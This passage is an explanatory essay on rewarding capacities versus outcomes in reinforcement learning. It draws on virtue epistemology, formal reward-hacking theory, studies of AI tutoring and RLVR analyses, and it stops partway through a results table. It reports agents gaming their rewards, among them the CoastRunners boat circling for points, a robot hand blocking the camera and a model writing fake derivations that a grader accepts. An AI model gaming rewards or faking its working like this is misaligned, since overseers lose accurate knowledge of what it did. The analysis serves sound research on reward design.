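# Whether to reward an agent for exercising a capacity or for the outcomes that capacity tracks

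## What does it mean to reward a capacity, or the outcome it tracks?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the *agent* learns by trial and error. It acts on an environment, such as a board game, a simulated house or a list of exam questions. At each step the agent takes in the state of the environment and picks an action. The rule it uses to pick is its *policy*, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability. The designer supplies a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to what the agent does. *Training* consists of letting the agent act, computing the reward, and adjusting the policy so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. The goal is to raise the expected total reward over time, often with later rewards counting for less.

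*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes from machine-learning research, gives the example of a home robot that learns to put away a mug by being rewarded for placing it in the sink and penalized for breaking it. It also describes how a designer who wants everything in its proper place might reward the robot for having little clutter in view, which the robot could achieve by hiding things under tables.

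Developers train language models in a similar way. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to make it better at tasks like mathematics and programming. Here the action is the text the model writes, and the reward can be as simple as 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

A designer who trains a model on algebra problems usually wants it to understand algebra, since somebody already has the answers to those problems. Understanding is a *capacity*, which is a stable ability, like reasoning or honesty, that an agent may or may not use on a given occasion. The agent *exercises* the capacity when it uses that ability. A *tracked outcome* is a result that usually accompanies the exercise, as correct answers usually accompany understanding. The designer can try to reward the exercise, or can reward the outcome and hope that the model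 develops the capacity too.

A capacity usually produces the outcome it tracks, but not always. Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does with it on a given occasion. A child can fail a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs just because the wording of the question confuses her, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, and a language model can fail the same test because it can't produce the required answer format. Success can also be misleading evidence of a capacity. In *Representation in large language models* (2025), a traveller called Maha can reach her destination without a map by following a rule about right turns. She can also have the map and do badly because construction is in her way.

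Two questions come up often in this area, and people often answer one when asked the other. The first is which behaviour the written reward favours, which can be calculated once someone has listed the things the agent could do. The second is what the trained agent comes to want, where "want" is shorthand for whatever the agent in fact pursues (its *learned objective*) and implies nothing about feelings. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely, but it does not copy the reward function into the agent. A model rewarded for correct answers might end up pursuing correct answers, a grader's approval, or little beyond a habit of doing algebra. These objectives can lead to the same behaviour throughout training and different behaviour later. "Goal misgeneralization" is when the agent then competently pursues the wrong one. The first question is easier, so it comes first.

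### Sosa's archer

Philosophers already have terms for the difference between succeeding and succeeding through skill. Ernest Sosa (2008), in *Knowing full well*, grades an archer's shot in three ways. The shot is *accurate* if it hits the target, *adroit* if it shows the archer's skill, and *apt* if it hits because of that skill. Sosa uses these terms to explain knowledge, which on his view is apt belief, or belief that is true because the believer was competent.

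Sosa illustrates the need for a third grade with an arrow that leaves the bow at just the right angle and speed. A gust of wind pushes it off course, then a second gust happens to push it back, and it hits the bull's-eye. The shot is accurate. It is also adroit, since that release would have hit the target in normal conditions. But the second gust explains the hit, rather than the archer's skill.

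Sosa's scheme also applies to non-human performers. Sosa says that bridges, hearts and thermostats "perform", though they have no motives of the human kind. Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies the scheme to a driverless car and concludes that its driving can be accurate, adroit and apt, though Anneborg denies that the car can reflect on its own competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa defines a competence as a disposition based in the performer that would make success at least highly likely in suitably normal conditions. Sosa later divided competence into skill, shape and situation. A review of *Epistemic Explanations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of a driver who has the skill but may or may not be in the right shape (awake, sober) or the right situation (a sound road, good weather).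 By that standard, a language model that runs out of room halfway through its working may have the skill but not be in the right situation.

The three grades line up with three kinds of reward:

- An *outcome reward* depends only on the result, so it pays for accuracy.
- An *exercise reward* is meant to depend on whether the agent used the capacity, whatever the result, so it pays for adroitness.
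- A *joint reward* depends on both.

A joint reward doesn't guarantee aptness, which is presumably what someone who chooses it wants. It requires a performance to be both correct and skilful, but not to be correct because it was skilful. The shot with the two gusts would therefore receive the full reward, as would a model that carries out a sound derivation and then prints a correct answer it obtained some other way.

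There is also no known way to check this claim in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics of Sosa's approach complain that we lack an adequate account of what it means to believe something "because of" a virtue. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) tries to apply several philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. For the definition based on intellectual virtue, it leaves open the question of how to test a model's predictions.

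### Three ways to solve a quadratic

The following example uses invented numbers. A language model is learning to solve quadratic equations like x² − 5x + 6 = 0, and every equation in its training set happens to have small whole-number roots (here, 2 and 3). Suppose the model can use three strategies.

- *Deriving* means doing the algebra. It gives the right answer 90% of the time, with slips accounting for the rest.
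- *Trying whole numbers* means substituting 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on until something fits. It gives the right answer 95% of the time.
- *Faking* means writing text that only looks like a derivation and putting a guess at the end. It gives the right answer 20% of the time.

A grader also reads the written work and awards 1 if it finds a derivation and 0 otherwise. It can't distinguish a real derivation from a fake one, so it awards 1 to both. The table gives the average reward for each strategy.

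| Strategy | Outcome reward | Exercise reward, as intended | Exercise reward, as graded | Joint reward, as graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deriving | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Trying whole numbers | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faking | 0.20 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| **Highest reward** | Trying whole numbers | Deriving | Deriving and faking tie | Deriving |

The outcome reward favours trying whole numbers. The reward is working correctly, since the answers are right and the check on them is exact. The problem appears only when someone gives the model an equation like x² − 5x + 5 = 0, whose roots are (5 ± √5)/2. On such problems, deriving the answer is still right 90% of the time, compared with 5% for trying whole numbers.

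How much of this is the reward's fault, and how much the training set's? If a fraction *q* of the training problems had other roots, trying whole numbers would earn 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.05*q*, which is 0.95 − 0.90*q*. That drops below deriving's 0.90 as soon as *q* exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. So a designer who made one training problem in ten an awkward one would have got deriving out of the plain outcome reward. That's a cheap repair, but the designer has to have thought of the shortcut first. (How often real models take shortcuts of this kind is a matter for measurement.)

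The exercise reward works as intended in the column that nobody can compute. In the column that somebody can compute, it scores deriving and faking equally. Faking takes no real algebra, so any small extra pressure, such as a penalty on long answers, would favor it. The resulting model would write convincing-looking algebra and be wrong four times out of five. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar problem, caught before training. The researchers searched their draft reward for exploits and found that fluent reasoning with no computation could earn full marks, so they added a requirement that the model show actual work.

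Of the first three strategies, deriving gets the highest joint reward by a wide margin, but a fourth strategy beats it. The model tries whole numbers to find the root, then writes something that looks like a derivation leading up to it. The answer is right 95% of the time and the grader always accepts the derivation, so this strategy earns 0.95. On problems with other roots, its accuracy falls back to 5%. The joint reward requires a right answer and an acceptable derivation, but it doesn't require the answer to have come from the derivation.

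### What a reward can be computed from

A reward function can use only the information it receives. For a language model, the three possible sources are the result, the written steps, and the model's internals, meaning the numerical activity inside the network while it produces its answer.

Outcomes are sometimes easy to reward because they are easy to check. Anyone can check a root, for example, by substituting it into the equation. But often the outcome that matters is too rare or too vague to reward directly, so the designer rewards a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Dharna and colleagues retell a well-known example from a boat-racing video game called CoastRunners. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, but they rewarded the game's score, which also goes up when the boat hits targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling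 and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

Written steps hold more information about how the agent reached its answer. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) compares an outcome reward with a reward on the beliefs an agent states along the way. With the same learning method, the belief reward gave higher accuracy in all nine settings (three models that handle images and text, each on three benchmarks), by 18.1% on average. So rewarding stated beliefs can improve outcomes. Still, a stated belief is only text, and an agent could fake it just as it could fake a derivation.

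The remaining option is to examine the model's internal mechanisms. Fierro and colleagues suggest that this might distinguish a model that recalls a fact from one that guesses it. Whether the method would stay reliable as a reward, with training optimizing against it, is a separate and harder question.

None of the three gives the designer the exercise of the capacity itself, and better instruments won't entirely change this. On Sosa's definition a competence is a disposition, so to say that the model used its understanding of algebra is partly to say what it would have done with different numbers in the equation. On any one occasion the model faces one equation and does one thing. The reward function receives a record of that one thing and has to infer the rest. **Every exercise reward is therefore computed from a proxy**, whether the proxy is the look of the written steps or a pattern of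 activity that tends to accompany real derivation. (The designer could of course test the disposition directly, by posing many varied equations and counting the right answers. That is a sensible idea, and it is an outcome reward.)

Proxies for exercising a capacity fail in much the same way as proxies for results. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people compared video clips of a simulated robot hand and picked the one where the hand came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object, and never learned to grasp. In another experiment they describe, a programmer wanted an agent to explore Pokémon Red and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had already seen. The agent stopped at a patch of animated flowers and water in the starting town because the animation kept producing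 new screens. The programmer fixed this by raising the threshold for novelty.

### Reward hacking

The general name for all this is *reward hacking*: getting a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) for its expected total under another. The two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

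J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ is an improvement under one reward function and a loss under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are *unhackable*, even if some policies tie under one function but not the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is backwards, so the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks two cleaning plans backwards, though it scores some plans equally when their true values differ.

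The main theorem severely limits when a proxy can safely leave things out. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose actions at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies in the same order. In the second case, the proxy is effectively the true reward. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case.

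The theorem holds because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. It is the sum of each action's reward multiplied by that frequency, with later visits counting for less. If policies are points in a space of these frequencies, each reward function is a uniform slope across that space. Unless one slope is flat or both point the same way, some direction goes up one and down the other. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when only the set of all nearly optimal policies is considered.

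When the set of policies is finite, an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward always exists, as long as the policies' frequencies do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) supplies this small extra condition.

The quadratic example shows both halves of this. Among the three pure strategies, the intended exercise reward and the graded one never rank two strategies in opposite orders. They differ only where one of them scores two strategies equally, so the pair is unhackable. The pair becomes hackable once mixtures are allowed. A model that derives half the time and tries whole numbers the other half earns 0.5 under both rewards. A model that always fakes earns 1 under the graded reward and 0 under the intended one. Switching from the mixture to faking therefore doubles the model's grade, but the model stops exercising the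 capacity. Real language models are stochastic policies, so the mixtures are the relevant case.

The theorem applies to both outcome rewards and exercise rewards, because the definition doesn't depend on which of the two functions is the "true" one. The pair is hackable if a designer cares about understanding and rewards correct answers, and also if the designer cares about correct answers and rewards understanding, even with a grader that never makes a mistake. That grader would score a model that derives half the time, fakes the other half, and is right on 55% of the training problems above one that tries whole numbers and is right on 95%.

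*Hackable* means that a bad trade exists somewhere among the policies, not that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues say this themselves, and concede that their definition is arguably too strict. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats the definition as canonical and also remarks on its strictness. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan propose a replacement in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They argue that designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for instance, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as people drive normally. Their definition therefore uses a *base policy* to represent ordinary behaviour, and requires a proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was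 under the base policy.

This seems closer to what people mean by the phrase, and it fits the idea of a tracked outcome well. Suppose that before training, the model derives its answers on 80% of problems and fakes them on the other 20%. Correct answers then correlate with deriving at about 0.66, which makes them a reasonable proxy. That correlation doesn't reflect trying whole numbers, because the untrained model never does it. If the model learns to do it during training, the share of problems on which it derives the answer falls from 80% to zero, which counts as hacking.

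Much then depends on the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for departing from it can guarantee some improvement in the true reward, and that a weaker penalty is enough when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward. But suppose the untrained model already derives some answers and finds others by trying whole numbers. Trying whole numbers is right slightly more often on the training problems, so correct answers correlate negatively with deriving, and by this definition they were never a proxy for the capacity.

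## Is exercising a capacity worth anything beyond its results?

The model that solves quadratics by trying whole numbers is a problem if it will meet other equations later. But suppose it never will, and that for as long as anyone uses it, it gets slightly more answers right than the model that does the algebra. If there is still a reason to prefer the algebra, then even a perfect outcome reward leaves out something that matters. If there isn't, a designer should care about capacities only for their results, and an exercise reward is at best an indirect way to get those results.

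### The road to Larissa

Philosophers have argued about a version of this question since Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is better than true belief, since someone with a correct belief about which road leads to Larissa will get there just as well as someone who knows. Plato answers that knowledge is more stable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* explains that a traveller who knows the road is less likely to lose confidence when it seems to head in the wrong direction.

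That's a sensible answer, but it implies that knowledge is better only because it is more useful. Once both travellers have reached Larissa, it's hard to see what the first one's knowledge added.

Linda Zagzebski makes the same point with coffee. A good cup from a machine that regularly makes good coffee is no better than a good cup from a machine that only occasionally does. Philosophers call this the *swamping problem*, because the value of the result swamps the value of the process that led to it. The underlying principle is that a property valuable only as a means to some further good adds no value when that good is already present. So if truth is all that matters, and a reliable source matters only because it tends to deliver truth, a reliable source adds no value to a belief that is already true.

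Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis object that anyone who accepts this principle should also accept its mirror image: if the further good is absent, a property that was only a means to it adds nothing either. A carefully reasoned false belief would then be no better than a careless one. Together, the two principles imply that good reasoning never improves a belief, which Carter and Jarvis find unacceptable. *In Defence of Swamping* (Dutant 2013) argues that the objection fails.

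A designer will recognize the pair of principles, since together they describe an outcome reward.

### Success that is to the agent's credit

The best-known reply is that how you reach the truth can matter for its own sake. Sosa and John Greco hold that knowledge is an achievement, meaning a success due to the person's ability, which Sosa calls "apt". They argue that achievements are valuable in themselves in a way that lucky successes aren't.

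A belief's history might make it more valuable now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Princess Diana's dress, which people value more than an exact replica just because Diana owned it, and not as a means to anything. So the coffee example may show only that we don't care about the history of coffee.

The harder part is showing that knowledge really is an achievement. Jennifer Lackey imagines a visitor to Chicago who asks a passer-by for directions and gets good ones. The visitor now knows the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Duncan Pritchard adds a case from the other side. An archer hits a target without knowing that every other target on the range has a forcefield that repels arrows. The shot still looks like an achievement, yet many philosophers have thought that the same kind of luck destroys knowledge: someone looking at the one real barn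 in a county full of fake ones supposedly doesn't know it's a barn. (Ordinary people mostly disagree. In one survey over 80% said that a person in such a case does know.)

Greco (2021) reports in *The value of knowledge* that Pritchard concludes understanding is the especially valuable thing, because only it is a genuine intellectual achievement. This fits the Chicago case, since a stranger can tell you the route, but you have to grasp for yourself why a proof works.

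The achievement view recommends that a designer reward answers that are right *because* of the capacity. A joint reward is the closest computable approximation. The view gives less support to rewarding exercise alone, since a skilful attempt that fails isn't an achievement. The designer must also still decide which capacity counts. Trying whole numbers until one solves an equation is a skill too, and an answer found that way is right because of that skill. Without something like Pritchard's preference for understanding, that answer is as much an achievement as one reached through algebra.

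### Activity, effort and Nozick's machines

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that the human good is activity of the soul in accordance with virtue. Having the virtue isn't enough, since a person could have it and sleep through life. He compares this to the Olympic games, where the crown goes to those who compete and not to the strongest people in the stands. This is close to saying that the value lies in exercising a capacity rather than in having it.

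In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes some product. Bradford thinks much of its value comes from exercising the will and reason that the difficulty calls for. This explains why someone might climb a mountain that has a cable car. But using this idea to design a reward function looks dangerous, because a model that earned more for overcoming difficulty would have a reason to avoid easy methods, or to write as if the problem were harder than it was.

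The most famous thought experiment on this question is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which can give you any experiences you like. You would think you were writing a great novel or making a friend while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Nozick expects you to refuse to plug in for life, and one reason he gives is that we want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

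This is good evidence that people care about more than experience. It's weaker evidence that they care about exercising capacities, because the tank also takes away the result, so nobody gets to read the novel. Nozick's less famous *result machine* is a better test, because it produces in the world whatever result you would have produced. The novel exists and is as good as yours would have been, but you didn't write it. Nozick thinks something has still gone wrong, because the machine is living your life for you.

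I find nothing in these arguments that extends them from people to language models. They concern what makes a life go well for the person living it, and whether anything can go well or badly for a language model is a separate dispute. A designer can agree with Aristotle that exercising a capacity is good for schoolchildren and still value an algebra model only for its answers.

### Value and expected value

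The opposing view is that we have all these intuitions because capacities are usually useful. In *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, Dutant (2012) argues that knowledge seems better than true belief only because we confuse value with expected value.

The quadratics show how this would work. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0, then for an equation whose roots aren't whole numbers, an unchecked answer has an expected value of 0.90 from the model that derives and 0.05 from the model that tries whole numbers. Once a check has shown both answers to be right, each is worth 1. We nearly always choose between sources before checking their answers, so we get used to ranking them by the expected value of an unchecked answer, and we go on doing so when a philosopher stipulates that both answers are true.

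Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson try to explain the extra value of knowledge by its usefulness. If a true belief came from a reliable process, they argue, the believer will probably use the process again and get more true beliefs. Kvanvig (2010), in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, replies that this depends on contingent facts about the future, and so can't explain why knowledge as such is better. That may well be right about knowledge, but a designer can rely on contingent facts. The model will be given more equations, and a reliable method will probably solve more of them.

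Usefulness can also explain some of people's reluctance to use Nozick's machines. People have spent their lives learning that it's useful to do things themselves and that machines break, and they may not be able to set this aside when asked. In 2010, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were *already* in an experience machine and could leave. Many chose to stay, which suggests that some of the usual refusal is attachment to whatever life one has now. But showing that an attitude has a useful origin doesn't show that it's mistaken, since parents' love for their children is useful too. The writer Peli Grietzer even argues that usefulness can support intrinsic value.

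If Dutant is right, the designer should reward results and choose carefully which results to reward. The only reason to want the agent to do real algebra is then so that it can solve equations the training set left out. Rewarding exercise would still be useful where nobody can check the results, because the exercise is evidence of how they will turn out.

### Practising with the answers to hand

Schools face this choice when they grade practice problems. A teacher sets a practice problem so that the pupil will exercise and strengthen a capacity, not because anyone needs the answer. Even so, the teacher often grades the answer.

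*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an AI model can supply that answer. The experiment ran in autumn 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely matched one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

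The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period. Control classes had their notes and textbook. "GPT Base" classes also had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. "GPT Tutor" classes had the same window, but with instructions for the model to give hints instead of the answer. The table shows the control average plus each estimated effect, on a grade scale of 0 to 1.

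| Condition | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| GPT Base | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.65 | 0.32 |

The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and lowered exam grades by 17%. The tutor version raised practice grades by 127% and had no detectable effect on exam grades. Practice grades alone would have made both tools look successful.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot did harm because pupils used it as a crutch. The most common message from pupils in that group was "What is the answer?" The chatbot might also have taught them mistakes, since it got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the working paper for the same study, gives a reason to doubt this. Where the chatbot was more error-prone, pupils did much worse in practice, yet the extra loss on the matching exam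 problem was small and statistically uncertain. Pupils who used the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam than they would have otherwise.

The comparison between the two tools doesn't isolate the effect of giving hints instead of answers, because the tutor's instructions also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. Its help was therefore more accurate as well as less direct. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which reproduces the main estimates from the released data, points out that the exam came minutes after the practice. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what pupils remembered a month later.

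There doesn't seem to be a direct replication yet. The closest thing is Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, who had American adults solve fraction problems with or without GPT-5 and then took the model away. On the last three problems, those who had had help solved 57%, against 74% for the others. The way the researchers excluded weak participants may have inflated that gap, so they ran a second experiment with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who said they had mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while people who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as those without any AI. (They chose for themselves how to use it, so the kind of help may not be the whole cause.)

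The losses may be larger over longer periods. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils and estimate that taking up AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered monthly exam scores by 20% within six months. Pupils who used AI but spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little. The study wasn't randomized and relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI, so I trust the direction of the estimates more than their size.

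Other experiments have found gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed an ordinary chatbot scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though chance could more easily explain the second figure. Most students who used the chatbot had it explain things. The few who just had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but lost that advantage when they wrote unaided a week later.

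*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students, and shares two authors with the Turkish study. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and most had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. The trial can't show which features of the tools were responsible.

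On the whole, AI help seems to damage learning only when it replaces the exercise of the capacity. This gives teachers a reason to reward the exercise, or at least to stop rewarding answers that pupils can get without it. But the studies don't show that the exercise has value of its own, because they all measure the loss by a later test, which is another result. People who value the exercise for itself and people who value it only for its results would disagree about a pupil who will always have the chatbot.

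### Papers their authors can't explain

Theoretical computer science is getting close to that situation. AI models now produce correct proofs of important results, and researchers can keep using them. *Explaining the New Policies*, by the organizers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's main conferences, says that AI has made it much easier to generate papers that solve important open problems without their authors understanding the problem or the area.

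STOC 2027 therefore requires a 20 to 30 minute video with each submission, in which an author explains the problem, the main ideas of the proof and how they overcame the difficulties. Authors can use AI to write the paper (with disclosure) and to prepare the slides, but must give the talk themselves. The conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. The conference also limits each author to five papers, names the authors to reviewers and makes submissions public. Even so, STOC's public list has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 in each of the previous two years.

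This is a joint reward, since a paper needs both a good result and an author who can explain it. The rule doesn't require the result to come from the author's understanding. An author who gets a proof from a model and then spends a month learning it satisfies the rule, and the organizers seem happy with that. They want the author to understand the result by the time of the conference. The video is a proxy for that understanding, and a recorded talk is easier to fake than answers to live questions, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote.

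The organizers' stated reasons are practical. People go to a conference to learn about new work, and a speaker who can't answer basic questions doesn't help them much. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the mathematician Terence Tao's similar worries about AI results in mathematics. In July 2026 an AI model helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. Anyone can verify the counterexample with a short calculation, but Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation of it. He observes that people who prompt a model for a result often can't answer questions about it, and that such results lead to fewer seminars, collaborations and newcomers to the field. The harm is mostly to future mathematics, so someone who values understanding only for its results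 has as much reason to regret it as Aristotle would.

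## Does rewarding right answers train the capacity that should produce them?

Someone who gets a proof from a model may not understand it, and it isn't obvious that the model does either. Whether it does depends partly on how its developers trained it. For problems with checkable answers, developers now commonly use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's final answer and nobody needs to read the working. If this also improves the working, developers can train the capacity to reason well by rewarding only correct answers.

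### Eight attempts at one equation

RLVR repeats one short cycle many times. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, use a typical version:

1. Take a problem with a known answer and have the model write eight solutions. The model picks its words partly at random, so the solutions differ.
2. Run a simple program that compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward, such as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
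3. Score each solution by how far its reward is above or below the average for the eight.
4. Adjust the network so that solutions with positive scores become more likely and solutions with negative scores become less likely.

Suppose the model from the quadratic example makes eight attempts at x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Three are sound derivations that reach 2 and 3. A fourth derivation is sound until an error in its last line gives the wrong answer. Two attempts find the roots by trying whole numbers. The last two are fakes, one of which guesses right. Six of the eight answers pass, so the average reward is 0.75. Relative to that average, each passing attempt scores +0.25 and each failing one scores −0.75.

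The sound derivations, the whole-number searches and the lucky fake all get the same reward, and the derivation with one slip gets the same penalty as the failed fake. The score also applies to every word of an attempt, so a false line in a passing solution becomes more likely along with the true ones.

Over many problems, though, training mostly discourages faking, because a faked answer is usually wrong and right only by luck. Trying whole numbers nearly always gives the right answer on problems like these, so training on more of them won't expose it as a shortcut.

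### When the right steps pay

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, work out which way the push goes on average. They treat a solution as a fixed number of steps. At each step the model picks one of several skills it already has, and a checker sees only the end result. For a skill A at a given step, they define the *task-advantage ratio* ρ as the chance of passing if the model picks A, divided by the chance of passing if it picks something else. Training on the solutions that pass then changes the model's preference for A by an average of

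ηγ² · P(A | pass) · (1 − P(A)) · (1 − 1/ρ).

Here η and γ are constants that set the size of the update, P(A) is how often the model picks A, and P(A | pass) is how often it picks A in solutions that pass. The update simplifies to ηγ² · [P(A | pass) − P(A)]. So it strengthens a skill if that skill is more common among passing solutions than among all solutions, whether or not it is the right skill.

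The quadratics show how this can mislead a designer, if we treat the choice of strategy as a single step. Suppose the model starts out deriving half the time, trying whole numbers 30% of the time and faking the other 20%. Deriving passes 90% of the time, against 65% for the other two strategies together, so ρ is about 1.4 and training favours deriving. It favours trying whole numbers almost as strongly, so both become more common and faking becomes rarer. As faking becomes rarer, the combined pass rate of the non-derivations rises. Once fakes make up less than a fifteenth of the non-derivations, that rate exceeds 90%, and training starts to make deriving less common. A designer who looked only at the early stages would have seen accuracy and real algebra rise together.

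RLVR provably finds the right sequence of skills when the right skill has an advantage at every step, meaning that ρ is always at least 1 + α for the right skill, for some positive α, and below 1 for every wrong one. The number of updates it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The right skill plausibly has this advantage in a lot of mathematics, because a mistake in one line of a solution usually makes the final answer wrong.

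The advantage can also be too small to use. Suppose a model is given *d* numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of a hidden subset of them. The model has to decide which numbers to include. Any wrong subset gives the right product half the time, so one right choice helps only if all the others are right too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, α is 1/2^(*d* − 1), or about one in half a million when *d* is 20.

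In a third example, training can settle on the wrong method even though the right one earns more reward. The prompt is 1 or 2, with equal probability, and the model appends two digits. Appending 1, 1 always passes, appending 2, 2 passes only if the prompt was 1, and nothing else passes. Suppose the model initially picks 1 with probability *p* at each step. If its first digit is 1, it passes as long as the second is also 1, which has probability *p*. If its first digit is 2, it passes only with a second 2 and a prompt of 1, which has probability (1 − *p*)/2. A first digit of 1 is therefore more likely to pass only if *p* is above 1/3. Below that, training moves the model towards 2, 2, where it stays, passing only half the time. Barzilai and colleagues think this may help explain why RLVR depends so much on the model it starts from.

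### What the totals reveal about the steps

An outcome reward also seems to waste information, since it gives one number for a whole solution instead of one for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that the waste is smaller than people had assumed. They imagine a learner with records of *n* attempts, each with *H* steps. Every step has a true reward, but the learner sees only the total for each attempt. It looks for a set of step rewards whose totals fit the records, and uses them to estimate how well any policy would do. With high probability, the estimate is off by at most a constant times

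√(*H*³ · *C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*).

Here |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the allowed chance of failure. *C* measures *coverage*, as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often the policy behind the records did. The number of records needed grows with *H*³, so solutions ten times as long would need a thousand times as many records for the same guarantee. The number would grow exponentially if the records had to cover every whole sequence of steps.

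The learner could set one step's reward too high and another's too low, so that the errors cancel in the attempt's total. Jia and colleagues' proof handles this by using the fact that different attempts pass through the same state. Because they reach and leave it by different routes, errors that cancel along one path show up in the totals of others.

None of this guarantees sound reasoning. Jia and colleagues define the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards. If those rewards measured soundness, the outcome would be the number of sound steps, and a grader would have to read the working to count them. If the outcome is just whether the final answer is right, the theorem applies only to learning to get right answers.

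The coverage condition also fits language models badly. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position. When a model writes text, its state is everything it has written so far, so once two solutions differ by a word, they can never reach the same state. As Jia and colleagues point out, coverage then has to hold for whole solutions, and *C* can grow exponentially with their length. Their result also concerns how much an ideal learner could learn from the data. A particular training method may still get stuck, as in the example with the two digits.

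Barzilai and colleagues' theorem assumes that the right steps have the advantage, which is in doubt when a shortcut is available. It also takes the model's skills as given, so it covers learning when to use a capacity but not acquiring a new one.

### Right answers with wrong working

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. The researchers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. One version learned from outcomes. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, the researchers trained it on the ones with right answers, and they repeated this for several rounds. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people, which guided it at every step. Human raters then looked for mistakes in the working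 behind right answers.

| Training | Wrong answers | Right answers with a mistake in the working |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

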